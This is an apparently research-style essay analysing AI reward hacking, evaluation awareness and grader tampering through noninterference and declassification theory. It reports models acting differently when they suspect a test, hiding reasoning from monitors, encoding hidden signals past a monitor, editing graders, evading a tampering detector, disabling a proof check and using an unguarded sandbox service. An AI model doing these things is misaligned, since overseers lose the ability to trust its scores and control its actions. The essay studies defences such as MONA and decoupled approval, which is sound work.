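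The text and a summary table both report that the year cue stayed decodable in Llama, although one figure caption puts the probe near chance. If the text is right, the model still had information about the year but no longer acted on it, like the idle reader. A successful probe can therefore show that a cue has reached the model, but not that the cue affects what the model does.

A probe's failure to detect information also doesn't guarantee that the information has no effect on the answer. Qwen kept agreeing with the flat-earther after the probe could no longer identify the type of user, so the information presumably reached the answer in a form the probe couldn't read. The evidence is limited because Santos-Grueiro measured each bad behaviour with one fixed prompt, so a fall in risk from 100% to 0% may mean only that the answer to that prompt changed.

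Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

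Measuring the leak requires comparing the 96% figure with how often the model has the same suspicion in real tasks. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would carry no information about whether a task was a test. If it were 50%, the suspicion would carry about 0.22 bits, assuming equal numbers of tests and real tasks. Evaluators also need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

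An informal experiment suggests that a cue can have a large effect on behaviour even when the behaviour reveals little about the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. If half of the runs included the line, knowing whether Fable 5.2 cheated would give only about 0.09 bits about whether the line was there, even though the line reduced cheating by about four fifths. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have acted partly as a warning.

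Anthropic, which develops Claude, has looked for similar effects inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is evidence of interference, but how much it matters depends on which choices changed.

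A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, giving invalid justifications. The theory of leakage assumes an observer who draws correct conclusions from the evidence, so it doesn't cover harm from such a false belief. Hiding every sign of a test or giving clearer evidence that the people were real might not have prevented the attack. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

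## The reward signal as a permitted channel

The leaks described so far reached the agent through channels that the designer meant to close. The reward also carries information about the hidden answers, but the designer has to leave that channel open. In the repository example, an agent that submits the fix named in the bug report and then sees its grade learns whether the report was right, which is 0.88 bits of information.

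Training depends on this information, so requiring strict noninterference from the hidden answers to the trained policy would forbid learning from the reward at all. Training would have to produce the same policy, or the same distribution of policies, whatever the answers were. Suppose two sets of training tasks look identical to the agent, but the fix named in the report is usually right in one set and the fix listed after it is usually right in the other. Only the rewards distinguish the two sets, so a training process that satisfied noninterference could not learn which fix to submit.

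### Flows into the parameters and into the context

Hidden answers can reach a policy during training, when they affect the rewards that change the model's parameters, or during a run, when they enter the model's context. The definition of noninterference used for the repository example and the replacement test both cover only the run, since they hold the trained policy fixed and vary the history. An agent that had memorised the right fix during training would submit it whatever an evaluator wrote into the history, and so would look like an honest solver. To detect the memorised answer by replacing answers, the evaluator would have to change them before training and retrain the model.

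*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) defines noninterference for training and answering queries together. The setting is an organisation in which each document is open to only some users. The system trains on the documents and then answers a query from a group of users. The system satisfies noninterference if any two document collections that agree on the documents open to the whole group give the same probability distribution over answers. A single model trained on every document generally fails this test, so giving everyone access to it amounts to declassification, the deliberate release of protected data. A model that looks documents up when the query arrives can pass, because the system can restrict the search to documents the whole group may read.

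The definition applies to benchmarks if the protected data are the answers to the test tasks. The trained model's outputs on those tasks may depend on the answers to the training tasks, but their distribution must be the same whatever the test answers are. Ordinary training satisfies this condition, but training on the test tasks violates it, even though the reward comes from the same grader in both cases.

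A model can learn test answers through the reward alone. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a model as contaminated by reinforcement learning if it was trained on a benchmark question and rewarded for its own responses, even if it was never shown the answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, created this situation by adding half of the problems from two mathematics competitions to a larger training set. They then tried to tell the added half from the other half using only the model's outputs.

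Existing detectors did little better than chance. Most look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability, but reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to reproduce a particular text. Tao and colleagues instead ask the model for a solution and then a different one, and compare the model's uncertainty at each step of the two. Rewarding a model for solving a problem tends to narrow how it reasons about that problem, so similar patterns of uncertainty suggest that it trained on it. This method improved on existing ones by up to 30% on a standard measure of detection. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for signs of the same rigidity in the model's internal layers, and report better results than methods that use only outputs. Either method can show that a problem was probably in the training data, but not that the model would have failed it without that training.

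Differential privacy offers a compromise between forbidding all influence from the answers and allowing any amount. It limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. If D and D′ differ only in one person's data, then for every set S of possible results,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Wutschitz and colleagues note that differential privacy with ε and δ both zero is equivalent to noninterference, provided that people can read the data they contribute. If we treat the answer to one task as one person's data and set δ to zero, a single answer can change the probability of training any given policy by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.11 when ε = 0.1. A pattern shared by thousands of tasks can still shape the policy. But if a hundred tasks share the same answer, the limit for that answer rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which gives it little protection.

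### Allowing the route through the grader

A designer may want to let answers affect the policy only through the grader. Rushby studied rules of this form for military systems, where information could move freely from lower to higher classifications but could move down only through a trusted component called a downgrader. Such a rule is intransitive because High may affect the downgrader and the downgrader may affect Low, but High may not affect Low directly. In training, the answers correspond to High, the grader to the downgrader, and the policy to Low.

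Ordinary noninterference cannot allow the answers to affect the policy only through the grader. If the answers may not affect the policy, purging deletes every action that records an answer, including those the grader needs. Rushby concludes that this prohibition would make sense only if the component in the middle consisted of two isolated halves, one receiving information and the other sending it, but a grader split this way could not base its rewards on the answers.

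Haigh and Young solved this by changing which actions the purge deletes, and Rushby made their solution precise. The analyst works backwards from the end of the sequence with a list of domains, which at first contains only the observer. If the domain that performed an action is permitted to affect some domain on the list, the analyst keeps the action and adds its domain to the list; otherwise, the analyst deletes it. An action therefore remains only if a chain of permitted effects could have carried its influence to the observer.

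Suppose the agent has submitted a fix for task 1, and three things happen before it looks at what it has received.

| Step | Action | Ordinary purge | Modified purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody records the answer to task 1 | Deleted | Kept, because the grader acts later |
| 2 | The grader sends the agent a verdict on task 1 | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | Somebody records the answer to task 2 | Deleted | Deleted, because the grader does not act again |

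Under the ordinary purge, the grader has no answer to compare with the submission, so its verdict may change and the system fails. Under the modified purge, the system passes this comparison if the agent would see the same thing with or without step 3. The system would fail if the agent could open the answer file, because step 3 would then change what the agent saw.

The unwinding proof needs only one change, to the step consistency condition. Originally, the observer's view after an action could depend only on the observer's view before it. Now the view after the action may also depend on the prior view of whoever performed the action. In Rushby's example, U sets one register to 1, V sets another to 2, W writes their sum into a third, and X reads the third. This satisfies a rule that U and V may affect X only through W. X would violate the rule if it read the first two registers and added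 them itself.

The modified purge restricts the route information takes, but not which information takes it. If somebody records both answers before the grader acts, the modified purge keeps both. The system would then pass even if the verdict on task 1 contained the answer to task 2. Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, attribute this objection to Roscoe and Goldsmith, who argued that any action by the downgrader "opens the floodgates". A stricter definition may not help enough. Van der Meyden (2012) points out in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* that a definition he had proposed himself still accepts a downgrader that forwards an email attachment without opening it. A grader that pasted the answer file into an error message would be doing much the same.

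Chong and van der Meyden therefore give the route a filter that specifies what information may pass. In one of their examples, the filter lets an election authority tell voters how many people voted yes. A system that announces only whether the yes votes reached half also complies, since it reveals less. A grader's filter might allow one bit per submission, pass or fail.

### What repeated scores reveal

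Even a filter that passes only one bit at a time can reveal the whole answer over repeated tests. Suppose the agent in the repository example has no access to the history, but can learn whether a fix passes before its final submission. Testing the report's fix first raises its success rate from 0.7 to 0.8, as it did for the agent that could test one fix. A second test raises the rate to 0.9. After a third, the agent either has a fix that passed or knows that the only one left is right, so it always succeeds.

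The same arithmetic applies when the agent attempts the same task several times during training. Each failure can make the agent less likely to try that fix again, until only the right one remains.

Scores on many questions at once are harder to interpret, but they can leak information in a similar way. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied competitions like those run by Kaggle. The organisers publish test questions and withhold the correct labels. Participants submit a list of labels, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again.

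In Blum and Hardt's attack, the participant ignores the questions. The participant submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least half, and combines them by majority vote on each label. A more effective version also uses the lists that score below half, by reversing every label in them. Its expected accuracy on n labels is about

Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

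With n = 10,000 labels and k = 400 lists, a random list gets 5,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, so a list is on average about 40 labels above or below half. After the reversals, every list is above half, and each has a probability of about 0.504 of being right on any given label. Of the 400 votes on that label, about 201.6 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. This average is 0.16 standard deviations above a tie, so the majority is right with probability Φ(0.16), or about 56%.

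The published version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves only about 200 votes on each label, so the constant falls from 0.8 to 0.56 and the accuracy falls to 54.5%. Blum and Hardt don't give a constant in their result, which states that the advantage over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

An accuracy of 56% is more than twelve standard deviations above chance. The best single list among the 400 would score only about 51.5%. The participant could instead change one label at a time and watch the score, which Kaggle gave to the nearest 0.00001, but 400 submissions would reveal only 399 labels and give an accuracy of about 52%. The majority vote does better with just one bit from each score, whether it is above or below half. Coarser rounding is therefore a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage still grows with √(k/n)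 when the rounding step is as large as 1/√n, which here is one percentage point.

The participant has learned nothing about how to answer the questions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the combined list scored no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle protects its final ranking by basing it on labels that never affected the public scores, but the public leaderboard remains inaccurate.

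### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. It announces a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the announced score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A participant who submits random lists therefore learns very little. Even without a margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record on average, because each record makes the next one less likely.

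The proof counts what the leaderboard can possibly reveal. To write down all of its responses, it is enough to list which submissions set a record and what the new scores were. With a margin η, there can be at most about 1/η records, so the responses to k submissions fit into

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is about 1,760 bits for 400 submissions. This is loose, since the attack used only 400 bits, but it grows very slowly, to about 2,900 bits for a million submissions. Because the responses can take only a limited number of forms, the participant has only a limited number of possible next submissions, and with enough labels it is unlikely that any of them scores much better than its true performance. After k submissions, the largest error on the leaderboard grows at most with the cube root of log k, whereas under the ordinary mechanism it can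 grow with √k.

The Ladder withstood a version of the attack adapted to it, with an error no larger than the luckiest random list would produce. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle's. This shows that the Ladder does little harm, but participants had hardly exploited the leaderboard, so it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed.

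One weakness of the Ladder is that a participant may hold several accounts and pool the scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents that share their results would pose the same problem. The Ladder is also a poor fit for training, because reinforcement learning needs information about which attempts were worse as well as which was the best so far.

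### What, who, where and when

Security researchers have many competing definitions of acceptable declassification. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts them by whether they limit what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. Intransitive noninterference limits where in the system information can be released.

A rule about what may be revealed divides the possible secrets into groups and requires the system to behave identically for all the secrets in a group. If a program may reveal only whether a number is odd or even, its visible output must be the same for every even number. Suppose a grader may reveal only pass or fail, and exactly one of four fixes is right. If the agent submits the second fix, it must see the same result whether the right fix is the first, third or fourth. A verdict on the third fix then splits this group, and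 at most one more verdict identifies the answer. Sabelfeld and Sands likewise point out that enough well-chosen tests of whether two values are equal reveal the whole secret, though more slowly than printing it would.

Rules about what information may be released can also disagree with rules about where in a program it may be released. One program that Sabelfeld and Sands discuss contains an authorised instruction to release the square of a secret, but the instruction never runs. The program copies the square directly into a public variable instead. A rule about what may be released might accept this, since the square was cleared for release, even though the information bypassed the authorised route. Similarly, an agent that read its verdict in the grader's private log would learn only what it was entitled to know, but through an unauthorised route.

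A system needs rules about who controls a release because an attacker may be able to steer a legitimate one. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are revealed, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*).

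The main example is a password checker, which must reveal whether a guess is right. An attacker could give the checker some other secret as if it were the stored password, then test guesses about that secret. A typical intransitive noninterference rule allows this because the information still goes through the checker, but robust declassification rules it out.

Robust declassification would also reject ordinary grading, because the agent's choice of submission affects what the verdict reveals. An agent that submits the second fix cannot tell from the verdict whether the right fix is the first or the third, but it could if it submitted the first instead. Myers and colleagues face the same difficulty with a customer who chooses which of two secrets to buy. They let the designer endorse the choice, which means marking it as one that an untrusted party may make. A designer could similarly endorse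 the agent's submission while still forbidding the agent to choose which answer the grader compares it with.

Endorsement doesn't limit how often the agent may choose, so timing needs a separate rule. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) attaches conditions to noninterference that depend on what happens before or after an action. For a grader, the condition could be that no verdict may affect the agent before the agent makes its final submission. The purge would then delete any earlier verdict, and the agent would have to submit the same fix without it.

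For the repository example, a strict designer might adopt one rule of each kind:

- **What:** the agent receives one pass-or-fail verdict per task.
- **Who:** the agent chooses its submission, but nothing else about the grading.
- **Where:** information about the answer reaches the agent only through the grader.
- **When:** the verdict arrives after the final submission.

The examples then break different rules.

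| Example | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| The copier takes the fix from the project history | Where |
| The grader prints the right fix in an error message | What |
| The agent gets one verdict before its final submission | When |
| The agent gets two or three verdicts before its final submission | What and when |
| The agent makes the grader use another task's answer | Who |
| The model trains on a task and later faces it in a test | When, and also what if it met the task repeatedly |
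| A participant combines 400 leaderboard scores | What and when |

The last row assumes that the strict rules apply to the leaderboard as a whole. Kaggle lets participants submit many times and see scores before they finish, so the attack might not break any of the organisers' written rules. It still produces a high score without any skill, using only a channel that the organisers opened on purpose. If a reward hack must use a closed channel, this attack qualifies only if a designer can close part of a channel, by limiting the total information that a series of permitted scores may reveal.

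## Tampering as a flow from the agent to the grader

The Lean run, in which the agent's submission switched off the proof check, was a failure of integrity, not secrecy. The same is true when an agent edits the tests, overwrites the file that holds its score, or misleads a judge.

Early secrecy rules for computers stopped people from reading files above their clearance and from writing to files below it. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, reversed both rules and ranked data by trustworthiness instead of secrecy. A program may not write to data more trustworthy than itself or read data less trustworthy than itself, because either could let bad data corrupt good data.

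Noninterference can express integrity if the agent and the protected data swap roles. For secrecy, the history was the source and the submission was the output. For integrity, the agent is the source and the score is the output. A complete ban on influence would be useless, since every submission would then get the same score, so the rule has to leave one route open. Let a be everything the agent does in a run, sub(a) the submission it hands in, and x everything the agent is not supposed to affect, such as the right answer and the grader's code as the designer wrote it. The system has integrity if, for all a, a′ and x,

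sub(a) = sub(a′) implies score(a, x) = score(a′, x).

If the grader behaves randomly, the two scores must have the same probability distribution.

Suppose the agent in the repository example submits a wrong fix and also edits the grader so that it gives every submission a score of 1. A second agent submits the same wrong fix, edits nothing, and scores 0. The system lacks integrity because the same submission received different scores. An evaluator can check for this by regrading a submission on a clean copy of the system. If the grader is deterministic and the score changes, something other than the submission affected the score.

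The thesis can now cover such cases by adding that a success is also a reward hack if it depends on the agent influencing the score by any route other than its submission.

### Changing the grader and fooling it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, either by editing the program or by skewing the feedback that trains it. In reward-input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and then stop driving.

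Their running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can flip each between +1 and −1 by standing on a particular tile. At first the function wrongly rewards rocks, but a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. In a second version, the agent can attach fake diamonds to its view of the world, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It then gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

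Let S be the state of the world, Θ the settings of the reward function and R the reward. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path action → S → R. Function tampering uses the path action → Θ → R, and input tampering a similar path through whatever determines the reward function's input. Each path can give the agent a control incentive, meaning that the agent can raise its reward by influencing something on the path.

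As with closed channels, what counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues define it relative to conditions the user assumes will hold, such as the agent not changing the reward function's source code. By their definition, an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward function without influencing the function is not tampering. For example, the model that summarised a nonexistent article gamed its grader but did not tamper with it.

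### Judging plans by the present grader

One remedy for function tampering is current-reward-function optimization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber. At each time k, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the reward function as it stands now, Θₖ.
2. It predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores all of those states with Θₖ, even if the plan would change the reward function along the way.
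4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever reward function is now in place.

An ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t. The new agent maximises the same sum with Θₖ in place of Θₜ.

Suppose the agent in the repository example has only the bug report, but could edit the grader to accept everything. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 1 if it edits the grader and 0.7 if it doesn't. An agent that judges plans by the present grader expects 0.7 either way, provided it submits the fix named in the report, so it has no reason to prefer editing the grader or leaving it alone.

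This removes the control incentive along the direct path from the action through the future reward function to the reward. A longer path can remain, because the future reward function also determines what the agent will do later. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its present reward function, even when the designer tries to correct it. On the grid, it walks around the user and collects rocks.

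The designer can also remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if it would follow its present reward function forever. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, assuming that the reward for a state does not depend on later settings of the reward function and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if, for example, other agents could read the reward function and cooperated only if they liked it.

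Input tampering needs a different remedy, since the current reward function would still reward a picture of a diamond. One option is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that has covered its camera lens with fake diamonds can still keep track of where the real ones are. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

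The method also assumes an agent that predicts and scores outcomes before it acts. In the usual training of language models, the model acts first and then receives whatever score the real grader produces. A designer could compute that score with a protected copy of the original grader, but then the protection, rather than the method, would keep tampering from affecting the score.

### Asking about one action while taking another

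*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) changes the training procedure instead. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and trains only on that rating.

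Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor's true rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, which adds 5 on average to both ratings. The average rating is then 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. The difference is 1, as it would be without corruption, so the agent learns to work.

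The general proof uses the same cancellation. It assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. Since the two actions are independent, this amount has no effect on the average training update. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings, for example by persuading the supervisor that they are good ideas. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, those ratings would average 5 in the example, compared with 1 for working. But an agent that initially tampered less than 10% of the time would still learn to work, because the average boost would be less than 1.

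They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change it by pushing a block. The table shows results for one task, using the policy-gradient versions of the approval agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
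| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval tampered no more than that. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before decoupling was added. The approval agents optimise only the next rating, so they tampered when they came across a block on their way but did not seek one out. Uesato and colleagues warn that optimising only the next rating might not be enough in tasks where the best route leads past an opportunity to tamper.

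The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen in training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the results show what happens when approval is accurate, but not whether people could give accurate approval.

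### A sealed room

A physical barrier can also remove an incentive. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero. The agent is myopic in that it maximises only the current episode's rewards.

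Without the room, a causal influence diagram would contain a path from the agent's action through the outside world to its reward. For example, the agent might gain control of whoever decides the reward. With the room, the action can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when the episode's rewards are already fixed. No path through the outside world leads to a reward the agent cares about, so it has no incentive to control the outside world. The design needs both the room and the agent's myopia. An agent that cared about later episodes could gain by influencing the outside world now, and a myopic agent with internet access could gain by influencing it during the episode.

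However, the agent acts on its beliefs, which may not match the diagram. It might suspect that its real reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and that it could persuade the operator to have somebody change that number later. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience would refute this. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram do not guarantee that an agent will behave nicely.

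The proposed solution makes the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside. If this is true of all sufficiently accurate models, then with a severe enough penalty on memory the agent will, with probability close to 1, eventually stop using models in which influencing events outside the room increases reward. The result applies only in the long run, and the algorithm would require far too much computation to build.

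The operator is inside the room, so the barrier does not protect the operator's judgement. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, the agent has an incentive to produce a convincing one, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues accept this failure because they think people can safely discover and correct it.

### Approval without hindsight

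*MONA* presents "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method for language models that targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA instead trains each action using only its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what actually happens.

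The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the difference in terms of control incentives. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the resulting state, every later state, and all rewards from then on. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval. This follows from the graphical criterion. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through each later state to a reward the agent is maximising. A MONA agent does not choose the action to maximise later rewards, so no later state lies on such a path. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action itself.

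The researchers tested MONA in three settings, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received lower rewards in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

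In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not detect. To confirm this with a check much like the replacement test, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

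The third setting was a grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released MONA data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that always hacked at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

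MONA's main drawback is that agents will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The paper's example is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer. If the approval perfectly reflects the value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

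The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, and reward hacking returned.

Heath tried a more realistic source of approval, a classifier trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned to push a box is unlikely to have learned the hack, which requires blocking a camera first.

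### Closing the path or removing the motive

Isolating the grader closes paths from the agent to the score. The other designs mainly change what the agent gains from using such paths, although the sealed room does this with a barrier.

| Design | Influence that no longer pays | Influence that can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated grader | Anything outside the submission, if the isolation holds | Harmful content in the submission |
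| Current-reward-function optimization | Changing the reward function later | Giving the function false inputs |
| Decoupled approval | Corruption that raises all ratings equally | Actions that raise only their own ratings |
| Boxed myopic agent | Anything outside the room | Deceiving the operator |
| MONA | Setting up a hack at a later step | Hacks in a single step, and misleading the overseer |

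Closing the path is enough if the designer has found every route to the score other than the submission, the barriers hold, and the grader judges the submission correctly. What the agent wants and how it learned to want it then don't matter. But the agent still has a motive to tamper, so during training it will benefit from any gap it finds, as the agent that evaded the tampering detector did. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable.

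Removing the motive does not require the designer to foresee each exploit, and it is enough if the method's assumptions hold, the agent's behaviour follows the incentives of its training, and occasional accidents are tolerable. But the path from the agent to the grader remains, and an indifferent agent may still use it. The agent that judges plans by the present grader expects 0.7 whether or not it edits the grader, so it might edit it as a side effect of something else. The MONA paper also warns that a model may hack for reasons other than its reinforcement learning, or set up a hack by accident and then exploit it.

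The two approaches are therefore most useful together. Barriers limit the effects of accidents and unexpected motives, and better incentives make the agent less likely to look for gaps in the barriers.

### Harm inside a permitted submission

The Lean run is a hard case for both approaches. The grader was already isolated, so regrading the submission on a clean machine would give the same full score. The agent affected the score only through its submission, so the run satisfies the definition of integrity given above.

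According to Zheng and colleagues, the fault was that the files the agent was allowed to submit included the checker's configuration. They compare the checker to a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority tricked it. This suggests a stricter condition. Suppose the verdict is check(c, p), where p is the proof and c is the checker's settings. The submission should determine p, and may interfere with the verdict that way, but c should be the same whatever the agent submits. The Lean run violates this condition because the submission changed c.

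A designer could enforce the condition by rejecting any submission that mentions the setting. Zheng and colleagues object that this would fix only one case, because other submitted files might affect the checker in other ways. They argue for a general boundary between the agent's work and whatever computes the outcome.

The methods that remove motives give less certain protection here. An agent that judges plans by the present grader would gain nothing from the exploit if "the grader" means a checker with its kernel check switched on. But if it means the whole rebuilding procedure, which reads its settings from the submission, the present grader already accepts the false proof and the agent has no need to change it. The exploit might also take only one step, in which case MONA's protection against multi-step hacks would not apply. An overseer could withhold approval after noticing the disabled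 check, but might also miss it and reward the exploit.

A designer can separate a proof checker's settings from the proof, but can't do the same for a person or a model acting as judge. Informative and misleading arguments both reach the judge as text, and both work by changing what the judge believes. Fixing c in advance would protect the judge's instructions, but not the judgement.

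## Who decides which channels are closed

Noninterference can be used to test whether information crossed a boundary only after someone has defined the boundary. In the thesis, the designer is supposed to do this by listing the channels that the agent may not use. A designer can "mean to close" a channel in at least three senses: they told the agent not to use it, they built a barrier across it, or they would have ruled it out if asked.

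A channel can be closed in one of these senses but not another, as in a run that Zheng and colleagues describe. The agent had to plan city districts in the video game Civilization VI. The folders with the reference solution and the tests were declared off limits, and the answer had to go in a third folder, where the agent's account had no permission to write. After failing to open the reference folder, the agent found that the service managing its sandbox (the closed-off environment it worked in) accepted commands without a password. It used this service to put its answer in the third folder. A validity check rejected the file, and the run scored 0.

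Zheng and colleagues count the run as a violation, even though no task file mentioned the service and nothing blocked it. The answer folder is the opposite case, since the task required a file there and the barrier looks like an oversight.

| Channel | Declared closed | Blocked | Designer would have closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference folder in the Civilization task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published labels in the billing task | Yes | No | Yes |
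| Service managing the sandbox | No | No | Presumably |
| Answer folder in the Civilization task | No | Yes | Presumably not |
| Project history in the bug that Le and colleagues studied | No | No | Unclear |

If "closed" meant blocked, the thesis would cover almost no cases, because an agent cannot use a blocked channel. Defining it as "declared closed" would exclude hacks that use a channel the designer forgot to mention. The task files that Zheng and colleagues propose are also instructions for a checking program, and an agent cannot obey a declaration it never sees.

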